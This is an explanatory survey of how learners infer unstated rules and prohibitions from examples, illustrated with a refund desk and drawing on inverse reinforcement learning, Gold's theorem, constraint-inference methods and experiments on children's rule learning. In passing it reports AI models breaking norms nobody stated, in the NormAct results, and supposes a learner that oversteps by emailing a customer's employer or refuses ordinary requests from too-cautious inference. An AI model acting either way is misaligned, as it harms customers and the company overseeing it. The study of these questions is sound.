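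The result is less alarming for the refund desk than it sounds, because the company can safely assume that its best agent isn't trying to cheat customers. It can also ask the agent whether a particular reply was a mistake. The agent's answer is more behaviour, so a contrived enough explanation could fit it too, but trusting the answer requires only the mild assumption that colleagues mostly mean what they say.

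In practice, the difficulty is in interpreting small exceptions. If the archive shows that one widow paid the fee, the reply to her could reflect a mistake or a limit to the waiver. If a learner has only the replies, its interpretation will depend on whatever assumption its designers built in.

### Wrong assumptions about the expert

Most methods assume that the expert either always acts optimally or errs at random and seldom makes serious mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people fit neither pattern exactly. Many people value the near future in ways that a constant discount factor can't describe, and many avoid risks that the standard models assume they are indifferent to.

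An agent at the refund desk might firmly believe that bereaved customers should not pay the fee, but overlook the death in 30% of cases because customers mention it in the last line. A learner that assumes entropy regularisation would infer from the 70% waiver rate that waiving beats charging by only ln(70/30), or about 0.85 if λ is 1. That is less than half the gap it inferred for checking a booking, so a minor convenience might outweigh the waiver in its decisions. More emails would increase its confidence in this wrong estimate without correcting it.

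Skalse and Abate mainly ask whether a slightly wrong model of the expert leads to a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one. They derive exact conditions for how far an expert may depart from each standard model before the learner draws faulty conclusions. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. This is a reason to improve the models, though Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate one.

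An alternative is to learn the model of the expert from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the expert's way of planning and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

Mistakes about which options the expert had can be especially damaging. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that the consequences are sometimes catastrophic. If the refund desk's software has no button for issuing vouchers, a learner that doesn't know this may infer that the agent disapproves of vouchers. The learner may also assume the agent decided against a reply that the agent never thought of.

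## Inferring prohibitions from what experts avoid

The refund agent has never sent money to an account other than the one that paid, and would refuse to do so. The agent has also never written a reply in rhyme, but only because there has never been a reason to. A learner inferring prohibitions from what the agent avoids has to tell such cases apart using only examples of acceptable replies.

### Gold's theorem

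In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked a similar question about language. Children learn mostly from hearing acceptable sentences, and adults rarely tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. In the paper's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold called a stream of acceptable sentences a "text" and contrasted it with an "informant", which also identifies strings that don't belong to the language.

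Gold treated a language as the set of its acceptable sentences. The learner receives these sentences one at a time, in any order, and each must appear eventually. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if at some point it guesses correctly and never changes its guess again.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof that this is often impossible, and the proof adapts easily to the refund desk. Suppose refunds are in whole pounds, and the agent may pay any amount up to a limit that the learner doesn't know. There may be no limit. Someone who wants to fool the learner can show it refunds of up to £100 until it settles on a limit of £100, then add refunds of £101 until it settles on £101, and so on.

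If the learner keeps raising its guess forever, it will see every possible refund amount, so the right answer is "no limit," which it never settles on. If it decides that there is no limit, the trickster can stop raising the amounts, and the guess will stay wrong. Sticking to an old limit doesn't help, because the refunds have already passed it. So every learner will fail on some order of examples, either when there is a limit or when there is none.

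A guess that is too wide is more serious than one that is too narrow. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) quotes Gold's remark that when a guess is too wide, "the sample will never tell you you're wrong." If the learner's refund limit is too low, a larger refund will eventually correct it, but "no limit" fits every refund the learner could ever see.

The theorem applies to any collection of languages that contains both an endless chain like this one, in which each language includes the one before, and the language that combines them all. Johnson complains that many scholars have misread the theorem as a result about complicated grammars, when the complexity of each language makes no difference.

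A little advance knowledge can remove the problem. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that Gold's learner can succeed if every language in the collection is finite. If the refund learner knew that a limit existed, it could guess that the limit was the largest refund so far and would be right once the agent had paid the maximum.

Gold's standard of success is also unusual because the learner must cope with every order of examples, "no matter how bizarre or misleading", as *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* puts it, but can take as long as it likes. Johnson argues that we can therefore conclude little from the theorem about children, who hear fairly normal speech and learn their language within a few years. He compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no difficulty for actual calculators.

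That is a fair point about children, but it doesn't help the refund desk much. Johnson also shows that a learner that must settle on an answer after a fixed number of examples can fail even with just two overlapping languages, because all the examples might come from the overlap. The refund desk's five replies all come from the overlap between "pay the card" and "pay whichever account the customer wants".

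*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) lets the learner make several guesses at once. Two guesses are enough for the puzzle about refund limits. If the learner always lists "the largest refund so far" and "no limit", one of these will eventually be right and stay right. The learner still won't know which, but it will know to ask before paying more than the agent ever has.

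The same paper partly responded to a much more positive result about learners that only have to generate new acceptable sentences, not identify the language. Such a learner can choose what to say, so it can avoid uncertain cases. A refund desk has less freedom because it has to answer whatever customers send.

### When absence counts as evidence

Gold's trickster can hold back any example for as long as necessary. An ordinary archive of emails has no trickster, so it's more reasonable to treat the examples as random samples of what the expert does. A learner can then reject a rule as too broad if the extra behaviour it allows never turns up.

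Children seem to learn some prohibitions this way. English speakers say "I like to swim" but not "I enjoy to swim", and *Identification of Probabilities* argues that no innate principle of grammar could explain the difference between the two verbs. A child who has heard "enjoy" many times, but never followed by "to", has some evidence that English doesn't allow it.

*The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) gives a formal version of this reply to Gold. If sentences are drawn independently from a probability distribution that a computer could calculate, a learner who sees only acceptable sentences will almost certainly identify that distribution eventually. This result doesn't contradict Gold's theorem, because it adds an assumption about how the examples arise. It also assumes an endless supply of sentences, so it doesn't guarantee anything about what a learner can infer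 from five.

To see how much a few examples can show, suppose someone rolls a die with either six or twenty sides behind a screen and calls out 3, 6, 1, 4 and 3. Both dice fit these rolls, but a twenty-sided die would probably have produced a number above six by now. Each roll has a probability of 1/6 with the smaller die and 1/20 with the larger, so it favours the smaller die by 20/6, or about 3.3 to 1. Together, the five rolls favour it by 3.3⁵, or about 400 to 1. Psychologists use the term "size principle" for this pattern, in which the narrower rules that fit the examples gain support with every example.

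Experts don't choose between their options as evenly as a die does, but the calculation is similar. Let *m* be the share of an expert's behaviour that a prohibition would remove. If the expert obeys the prohibition and otherwise keeps the same preferences, the remaining options have to fill the gap, so each becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − *m*). After *n* independent examples that all comply, the evidence favours the prohibition by

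(1 / (1 − *m*))ⁿ to 1

For the die, *m* is 14/20, or 0.7, because a six-sided die can't land on 14 of the 20 numbers, and 1/(1 − 0.7) is again about 3.3.

| Share of behaviour the prohibition removes (*m*) | Odds after 5 examples | Odds after 50 examples | Examples needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13 to 1 | Over 100 billion to 1 | 6 |
| 10% | 1.7 to 1 | 194 to 1 | 29 |
| 1% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 299 |
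| 0.1% | 1.005 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 2,995 |
| 0% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | No number is enough |

The learner multiplies these odds by the odds it gave the prohibition beforehand. If it gave a prohibition a 10% chance of being real, five examples would raise that to about 59% with an *m* of 40%, but only to 10.5% with an *m* of 1%.

The figures in the last column match those for spotting a rare exception, because both calculations depend on the chance that something does not appear in *n* examples. But here *m* measures how often the expert would do the forbidden thing if it were allowed, which depends on how often the situation arises and how tempted the expert is. If the expert has no wish to do something, its absence from the examples is no evidence that it is forbidden, however many examples there are.

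### What the five refund replies reveal

Suppose the learner expects an agent with no prohibitions to write more than four sentences in 40% of replies, to waive the fee after a death, and to grant requests for a refund to a different account, which make up one in 200 requests. It also assumes that third parties never write in. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

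| Possible prohibition | Real? | Share of replies that would otherwise break it | Odds after five replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing more than four sentences | No | 40% | 13 to 1 |
| Waiving the fee, even after a death | No | 2% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Sending a refund to another account | Yes | 0.5% | 1.03 to 1 |
| Confirming travel to a third party | Yes | 0% | 1 to 1 |

The five replies most strongly support a prohibition that doesn't exist. A learner that relied on them alone would become strict about length and stay lax about fraud. It could correct this if it already knew that companies often worry about fraud and seldom forbid a fifth sentence, but that knowledge would not have come from the examples.

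A single email can give much stronger evidence of a prohibition if the customer asks for something that may be prohibited. Suppose a customer asks for the refund to go to her sister's account, and an agent with no prohibition would agree 95% of the time. If the agent refuses, that one reply favours the prohibition by 20 to 1. A learner that saw only where refunds went, and not what customers had asked for, would need about 630 refunds to get equally strong evidence.

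The company can make up emails that give the agent stronger reasons to use another account than customers usually do. For example, the customer might be stranded abroad with a lost card and need the money that evening. If the agent still refuses, the learner has good evidence of a prohibition. If the agent agrees, the company has found either an exception or a weakness in its fraud controls, and should find out which.

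### Looking for the shortcuts an expert declined

Robotics researchers have developed ways to automatically find the shortcuts that an expert avoided. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from the idea that a competent expert who takes a long route probably had a reason not to take a shorter one. Their program is given the expert's start and end points, the movements that were physically possible, and the quantity the expert was trying to minimise, such as distance. It then generates possible routes that would have reduced that quantity further. Each of these must break some rule that the program has yet to infer.

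The program divides the space into squares and looks for a set of forbidden squares that explains the expert's choices. No demonstrated route may touch a forbidden square, and every more efficient route must cross at least one. A shortcut through many squares reveals little, because any of them could be the forbidden one. So the program also tries changing only a small part of a demonstrated route, which narrows down where the forbidden square must be.

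Chou and colleagues illustrated this on a grid of 25 squares with a hidden U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden squares.

| Demonstrations | Possibilities left, using only the routes taken | Possibilities left, also using the shortcuts declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
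| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three possibilities differ in which of two squares are forbidden. No available shortcut passes through just one of these squares, so more demonstrations with the same goal can't show which possibility is correct.

Chou and colleagues also proved that a learner can only be certain about squares near the edge of a forbidden area. A route to the middle has to cross the edge first, and the ban on the edge is enough to explain why the expert stayed away. Similarly, if the refund agent never opens customers' passport scans, the learner can't tell whether copying them would also be forbidden. When the goal is to minimise distance, the learner can't infer any prohibitions from a straight route, because no shorter route exists. Most of the refund desk's emails are equally uninformative, because the easiest reply is also acceptable.

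Experts sometimes take a long route for no good reason. In a driving-simulator experiment, Chou and colleagues allowed for this by treating a shortcut as certainly forbidden only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the human driver's route. They gradually lowered the probability that a shortcut was forbidden to zero as its cost approached the driver's. The results were less accurate than with ideal demonstrations because the program sometimes classified safe shortcuts as forbidden.

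### Adding prohibitions one at a time

Chou and colleagues' program can find many sets of prohibitions that fit but has no general way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how likely each would make the demonstrations. They assume a noisy expert who chooses each route with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. The most likely prohibition is then the one with the largest *m*, meaning the one that rules out the largest share of expected behaviour without ruling out anything the expert did.

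For instance, suppose the agent has three ways to answer the customer who wants to use her sister's account.

| Reply | Reward | Expected share with no prohibition | Expected share if other accounts are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the sister's account | 3 | 84% | 0% |
| Explain the policy and pay the card | 1 | 11% | 73% |
| Pass the request to a supervisor | 0 | 4% | 27% |

If the agent explains the policy, a prohibition on paying the sister makes that reply 6.4 times as likely, so the algorithm adds the prohibition. It then recalculates the shares and looks for another. A prohibition on involving supervisors now removes 27% of expected behaviour and makes the agent's reply about 1.4 times as likely as before.

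Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would go on to forbid everything the agent hasn't done. Scobee and Sastry stop adding prohibitions when the next one would improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour by less than a set threshold. They measure this match with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this example falls by ln 6.4, or 1.86, for the ban on other accounts and by 0.31 for the ban on supervisors. The threshold in their main experiments was 0.1, so the algorithm would add both bans, even after a single reply, because this measure doesn't depend on the number of examples.

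Their tests show the same weakness. On a grid of 81 squares, with low thresholds and fewer than ten demonstrations, the algorithm matched the recorded behaviour closely but produced many false prohibitions. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, it correctly found several prohibitions but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so almost nobody would have moved that way even if it were allowed.

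Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first had people cross the empty floor so the algorithm could learn how people walk when nothing is in the way. It then used the later routes to infer that there was an obstacle in the middle. It marked enough of the obstacle's squares to make walking through it unlikely, but it also marked three clear squares elsewhere.

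The refund desk could borrow the idea of recording behaviour before and after a change. If the company forbade refunds to other accounts last March, replies from before then would show what agents do without the prohibition. This comparison would be much harder for a norm as old as the desk.

The method also requires every demonstration to comply with the prohibition. If an agent once sent a refund to the wrong account, the algorithm would discard the prohibition, even with thousands of correct refunds in the archive. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this requirement in future work. Until then, the company should remove known mistakes before using a method like theirs.

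### Why varied tasks help

As the supervisor example shows, a learner can easily mistake something the expert didn't do for something forbidden. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) address this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* by using demonstrations of several tasks that share the same prohibitions. For example, a guest in someone's kitchen shouldn't break the plates whether they are making toast or washing up. If an action is merely unhelpful for one task, an expert may well use it for another, which shows that it is allowed.

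The method alternates between two programs. The first searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current prohibition. The second searches for a prohibition that this behaviour would violate more than the expert's does. The process stops when the resulting behaviour earns at least as much reward as the expert's and is about as safe. With several tasks, a single prohibition has to account for all the experts' behaviour.

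Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the experts went around them. When the learner was trained on demonstrations of only one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate set of walls for each task and combining the ten results didn't work either. But when the learner was trained on all ten tasks together, it roughly recovered the real maze.

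This would help with the false rule about length. If the same agent also answers complaints, and some of those replies are ten sentences long, the learner can rule out a general ban on long replies. It might still conclude that refund emails have to be short. Both kinds of work would be consistent with the prohibition on using other accounts, but the complaint replies would be further evidence for it only if some of those customers had asked for a different account.

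Kim and colleagues worked out that, to identify a prohibition exactly, a learner needs as many distinct experts, each with a different task, as there are combinations of a situation and an action. A desk with 100 situations and four possible actions in each would need 400 experts. Only experts who could earn more by breaking the norm count towards this total.

They regard identifying the prohibitions exactly as unrealistic, and as unnecessary if the learner will face tasks similar to those it has seen. The learner then only needs to know the prohibitions it would otherwise be likely to break, and enough varied tasks will reveal most of these.

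This is reasonable when the learner has the same goals as the expert, but a language model may be inclined to do things that would never tempt the expert. A model trying hard to be helpful might offer to email a customer's employer to explain an absence. The expert agent would never bother, so the agent's replies contain no evidence about whether this is acceptable, no matter how many tasks they cover.

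### The assumption that the goal is known

The methods of Chou, Scobee, Kim and their colleagues all require the expert's goal as an input, because they use it to calculate what the expert would have done without the prohibition. An engineer usually supplies this goal, but in their walking experiment Scobee and Sastry learned it from people crossing the empty floor.

Assuming the wrong goal can make the evidence look much stronger or weaker than it is. If the learner assumes that the refund agent's main goal is to please customers, the agent's refusal to pay the sister's account favours a prohibition by 20 to 1. But if the agent's main goal is to avoid typing in new account details, it might have agreed only 10% of the time even without a prohibition, so the same refusal favours a prohibition by just 1.1 to 1.

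Inferring the goal from the same replies doesn't solve this, because many goals fit any set of examples, which is why Chou and colleagues assumed the goal was known. If the learner treats a prohibition as another penalty in the reward function, it can't tell whether the expert was avoiding the penalty or pursuing the goal.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can also miss limits that experts respect. Suppose the company lets agents waive the fee as a goodwill gesture in up to 10% of cases, and an agent who likes to please customers waives it in exactly 10%. A reward function with no separate limit can explain this mixture only if waiving and charging are equally good. Waiving the fee every time would then be just as good, and a learner that did so would break the company's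 limit.

### Trusting only mixtures of what experts did

Lindner and colleagues' method does not require knowing the goal. They assume that several experts have different, unknown goals but obey the same limits on the average amounts of certain features, such as money spent or time above the speed limit. If two experts both stay within these limits, anyone who follows one expert's policy in some cases and the other's in the rest will also stay within them on average. The learner may therefore follow any policy with the same average features as some mixture of the experts' policies.

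For example, suppose one refund agent spends an average of £2 per email on waived fees and £6 on goodwill payments, while another does the reverse. The company limits the total to £8, but the learner doesn't know this. Using each agent's approach for half the emails would cost an average of £4 for fees and £4 for goodwill, which is within the limit. A learner that spent £6 on both, because it had seen one agent spend that much on fees and the other spend that much on goodwill, would go £4 over.

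Lindner and colleagues proved that every policy in this set is safe as long as the experts obeyed the limits, even if the experts pursued their goals badly. They also proved that the set can't safely be any larger. For any policy outside it, some combination of goals and limits would explain everything the experts did and still forbid that policy, and the learner can't rule out that combination without further assumptions. In practice, the learner has to estimate the averages from a finite number of cases, so the guarantee is approximate.

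They tested the method on grids of 100 squares with limits on how often the learner could enter certain squares. Over 100 random runs, the method consistently produced safe behaviour and came closer to the best safe result with more demonstrations. None of the versions based on inverse reinforcement learning was reliably safe, not even one that knew the experts' goals.

The researchers also simulated a car at a crossroads. The learner saw demonstrations of left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another test, it learned among cautious drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both cases, and with about 200 demonstrations it also performed well. When it couldn't find an acceptable way to drive, it waited at the crossroads. The inverse reinforcement learning versions mostly avoided crashes but ignored limits that conflicted with their goals, such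 as the speed limit and the distance from other cars.

Kim and colleagues, who were developing their own method at the same time, called this approach elegant but objected that it only lets the learner replay what experts have already done, so it could perform very badly on a new task. The driving test is partial evidence against this, since the car drove straight when the examples showed only turns, but the new task still had a lot in common with the old ones. Which method is better depends on what the company would rather risk. Kim and colleagues' method can be more useful when the goal is known, while Lindner and colleagues' method is safer when it isn't.

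For the refund desk, the main advantage of trusting only mixtures of the agents' policies is that it works even for actions no agent was tempted to take. If no agent has ever sent money to another account, no mixture does so either. The same is true of telling a husband whether his wife was on a flight, even though nobody at the desk has considered it. However, the learner's features must record where the money went and who was asking, so someone has to realise beforehand that these details might matter.

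The method is just as strict about actions that no agent happens to have taken. A learner with only the original five replies would have one agent's behaviour and no other to mix it with. When a widow wrote in, it would either charge her the fee or leave her email unanswered.

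## What learners assume about cases no example covers

If a widow writes to the refund desk and none of the five expert replies covers her case, a learner that does only what it has seen experts do has no reply to give her. Another learner might waive the fee because nobody has told it not to. The five replies are consistent with both approaches, so each learner's assumption about uncovered cases must come from somewhere else.

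Philosophers call such an assumption a closure principle, because it closes the gaps in an incomplete set of rules. The principle of natural liberty permits anything that no rule forbids, while the principle of residual prohibition permits only what some rule allows. A visitor would normally assume natural liberty in a public park but would be wise to assume residual prohibition in a laboratory. Engineers have to choose too. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts from natural liberty and adds prohibitions one at a time, while Lindner and colleagues' learner comes close to residual prohibition.

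Natural liberty, the assumption that whatever isn't prohibited is allowed, can go badly wrong when the written rules are incomplete. Gaus and Nichols (2017) give an example in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, from a cricket match between Australia and New Zealand in February 1981. With one ball left, New Zealand could avoid defeat only by hitting it over the boundary without a bounce. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made that impossible. Officials ruled that this was within the written rules, but it broke an unwritten one that everyone knew, and the furor eventually drew in the Australian prime minister.

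### Mice and coloured barns

Gaus and Nichols suspected that when people learn an unfamiliar set of rules, the closure principle they adopt depends on how the teacher phrases the rules. They tested this in a series of experiments, which they extended in *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus 2018). One design used a farm where mice have to follow "the rules of mice".

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated it in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*. In their version, a farm has a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn. An older mouse teaches the other mice the rules, and the rule book contains only two. Forty adults read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, another forty read that mice must not visit them, and a further forty read that mice must visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible, obligatory and forbidden it was for a mouse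 called Marky to visit the green barn.

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

None of the rules mentions the green barn. People who had learned two permissions concluded that Marky was not allowed in, while people who had learned two prohibitions concluded that Marky was allowed in.

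Nichols and Gaus explain this by proposing that learners assume a teacher knows all the rules and states the most useful ones, which makes omissions informative. Leaving the green barn off a list of barns that mice may visit suggests that it is forbidden, while leaving it off a list of forbidden barns suggests that it is allowed. Some participants reasoned this way. One pointed out that nothing had ruled out the green barn, "so until expressed it is allowed."

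The evidence for residual prohibition was weaker at first. In two of Gaus and Nichols's experiments, with 114 and 49 people, learners taught prohibitions clearly favoured natural liberty, but the answers of learners taught permissions did not differ significantly from chance. In a later experiment with 93 people, the difference between the two groups was large. A third group, taught a mixture of permissions and prohibitions, gave answers that differed strongly from those of people taught only permissions but barely from those of people taught only prohibitions, so people lean towards liberty when the teaching is mixed.

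Nichols and Gaus also found that people were less ready to assume an action was permitted if it could do harm. At a refund desk, this caution helps only if the learner recognises the harm, and the learner may miss it in a transfer to a customer's sister, which looks like a favour.

Children don't start out with quite the same assumptions. Stegall and colleagues told the story in simpler words to 103 children aged four to six. Of the 35 taught prohibitions, 25 said the green barn was okay, and the older children were more likely to say so. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) studied 120 children of the same ages and found that those taught prohibitions remained restrictive about new cases until they were five. So it would be rash to assume that every kind of learner will infer natural liberty from a list of prohibitions.

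### Why approved examples may teach too much caution

Each of the refund desk's five replies shows something the desk accepts, and none contains a prohibition, so the set looks like a complete list of what is allowed. A learner that read it that way might refuse to resend a lost booking confirmation or correct a misspelt name on a ticket, and it would not waive a fee.

The company could make this worse by choosing its examples with care, because the learner might then take every omission as deliberate. The statement in the mouse story that the book has only two rules encourages the same inference. A learner that knows the company picked a few replies at random from the archive has no reason to draw conclusions from what they leave out. The company should therefore tell the learner how it picked the examples and whether they are meant to be complete.

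However, a demonstration is also a bit like an obligation. When the agent refunds the fare, less the fee, to the card used to pay, the example shows how the desk handles such an email, not just one response it tolerates. The adults who learned that mice must visit two barns answered much less uniformly than the others. Their average rating of 4.02 for whether the green barn was permissible was not significantly above the midpoint of the scale. The standard deviation was 2.27, close to the largest possible with that average, so most of them must have answered near one end or the other. They were significantly inclined to say that the barn wasn't forbidden. Of the 33 children who learned obligations, 23 said that it was not okay for Marky to go in.

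So two sensible newcomers could read the same five replies and disagree about whether anything else is allowed. Stegall and colleagues suggest that culture could also matter, because adults in societies with stricter norms might assume that an obligation restricts everything outside it. But all these experiments taught rules in words, and people may treat recorded replies differently.

Gaus and Nichols think natural liberty is the better principle for a society to adopt. In an open society people constantly meet circumstances that no rule anticipated, and if they are free to act, they can find out what works. Some political philosophers object to any such presumption. As Gaus and Nichols describe it, they worry that liberty is accepted without argument while claims of equality and justice have to be argued for.

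The argument from novelty is somewhat persuasive at the refund desk, where a learner that needed a precedent for everything couldn't help with a new kind of email. But the argument is strongest when mistakes do little harm and people can forbid whatever turned out badly. If the learner pays a thief, forbidding such payments afterward won't recover the money.

### How broadly learners read a prohibition

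Suppose the company adds an example in which the agent refuses to pay the sister's account. The learner now knows that something is forbidden, but it still has to work out how far the prohibition extends. It could conclude only that it must not send money to a new account itself, or that it should also step in when it notices that someone else has just changed the account on a booking.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied this choice in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes the experiments. Participants saw examples of people breaking a rule by doing something that caused a certain kind of outcome. They readily extended the rule to other acts that caused other outcomes of that kind, but they did not count it as a violation when someone merely failed to prevent such an outcome. They counted these omissions as violations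 only when the examples included some.

Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants in the earlier study settled on the narrow reading after just one violation.

Nichols and colleagues attribute this to the size principle, by which narrower rules gain support from every example that fits them. May (2023) illustrates this with promises in a review of Nichols's book *Rational Rules*. Adults tell children not to break their promises and hardly ever tell them to stop other people breaking theirs. If the rule were to minimise all promise-breaking, the examples would still fit it, but it would be odd that nearly all of them concerned the child's own promises.

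A rival explanation is that people are born expecting rules to be about acts. Ayars and Nichols tested whether this expectation could instead come from experience. They taught some participants three rules against allowing an outcome and others three rules against producing it. The first group was more likely to think that a further, unrelated rule also covered allowing. Three such rules had more effect than one. In another experiment, people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

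This shows that the expectation can shift within a single session, though it doesn't prove that the expectation is learned in ordinary life. If several of a company's examples show agents stepping in to stop a problem they didn't cause, the learner is more likely to treat a new prohibition as a reason to step in too. If the examples only show agents refraining from things, the learner will probably only refrain as well.

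Learners also have to judge whom a norm covers, for instance whether refusing a husband's request means refusing an employer's. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, 480 adults and 120 children watched people from one of two unfamiliar groups break a new rule. Stegall and colleagues' summary of the study says that adults could infer from a handful of violations whether the rule applied broadly or narrowly, and that children did so in the same way by age seven.

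Researchers disagree about how much of real morality this explains. Proponents of an innate moral grammar object that the rules in these experiments are far simpler than the ones every normal child acquires. Children come to understand self-defence, duress and honest mistakes. They also understand that people can be at fault for taking an unreasonable risk and sometimes have a duty to rescue. Learning such rules requires comparing what a person did with what they could have done instead, and the experimenters assume that the learner already has ideas such as cause and intention.

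For someone choosing examples, it hardly matters whether these ideas are innate or come from years of experience. Either way, the participants who learned a rule from one violation relied heavily on ideas they already had.

May accepts much of Nichols's account but points out that broad rules are common. People often wrong each other by not paying debts, not answering emails or forgetting birthdays. He also notes that parents rarely spell out the exceptions to rules against lying or stealing. Children learn later that white lies are an exception, partly by seeing that they go unpunished and partly by noticing that being told one doesn't hurt much. A learner at the refund desk can learn exceptions this way only if someone tells it how its replies turned out.

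*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, that people shouldn't leave a moral rule as narrow as they found it. They can ask what the rule is for and extend it to any case where the same purpose applies, as legislators do when they close a loophole. A learner that knew why the desk refuses other accounts would also be suspicious of a booking whose account details changed yesterday. But nothing in the five replies reveals that purpose, so the learner would have to go beyond the examples to read the rule this way.

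### The case that a few examples are enough

The people in these experiments had no background knowledge about the rules of mice, whereas a language model has a detailed prior about customer service from its training.

That is the basis of the strongest argument for relying on a few examples. On this view, the examples only have to indicate which of the tasks the model already knows is the one at hand. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) developed the idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, and Tong, Zeng and Zhang's work on ambiguous examples starts from the same picture. In symbols,

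P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

The left-hand side is the probability the model should assign to a task given the examples. It is proportional to the task's probability before the examples, multiplied by how well the task predicts them.

Suppose a model has encountered three refund policies. Before seeing the examples, it assigns a 60% probability to charging a fee but waiving it after a death, 30% to always charging the fee, and 10% to never charging it. The five replies all deduct a fee, which rules out the third policy. They fit the other two equally well, so the probabilities of those two rise to 67% and 33%. If the model follows the more probable policy, it will waive the widow's fee even though no example shows a waiver.

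The model recognized a familiar task and inferred the waiver as part of it, and it might infer condolences and some wariness about fraud in the same way. This gives it a great advantage over the children and the mice. But the waiver was twice as likely as the alternative both before and after the five replies, so a model with a different prior could have seen the same replies and charged her.

The best-known evidence for this view is *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge in its initial training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

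Only 13 of the 1,000 examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The researchers judged the model's answers safe for 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. The model refused outright to give a celebrity's address, for instance, but it was more likely to answer unsafely when the bad intent was only implied.

This is a remarkable result for 13 examples, and it would be hard to explain unless the model already had a good idea of what a harmful request is. It is still a poor safety record. Ten prompts are too few to measure the failure rate precisely (the true share of safe answers could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten), and models have improved greatly since 2023. The result is relevant to the refund desk because of where the failures were. A thief who has broken into a customer's mailbox will send a polite email that doesn't mention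 the break-in, and the only sign of trouble may be the request itself.

### Norms that models know and fail to apply

More recently, *NormAct* (Zhao, Song et al., 2026) directly tested whether models follow norms that nobody mentions. It uses 550 scenes in a simulated world. In each scene, a model receives a first-person view, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions, and has to plan what to do. It can always reach the goal in either an acceptable or an unacceptable way. For example, it can cross a road at the crosswalk or walk straight through the traffic. The scenes also involve queues, private rooms, shared objects and other people's belongings.

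The instructions don't mention the norm, but the picture shows enough to tell that it applies. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. The most common outcome, in 779 of the 1,650 trials, was a plan that reached the goal but broke the norm. The models acted as if anything the instructions didn't forbid was allowed.

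Zhao and colleagues then gave the models hints. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. Stating the rule to avoid private rooms raised compliance with it from 0.7% to 71.3%. The models could evidently follow many of these norms but failed to do so without a hint.

It could have been for lack of knowledge, and a further comparison with Gemini 3 Pro tested that.

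| What Gemini 3 Pro received besides the scene and the goal | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad category of norm | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant objects and where they were, with no norm | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

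General knowledge about norms, supplied as five norms retrieved from a database, barely helped. A description of the scene that contained no norm helped almost as much as the rule itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harder part is noticing which details call for a norm. The comparison is slightly biased against the database, because they didn't check whether the retrieved norms were relevant. The description was also a bigger hint than it seems, because a person chose which details to include, and anyone told only about a queue will guess that the queue matters.

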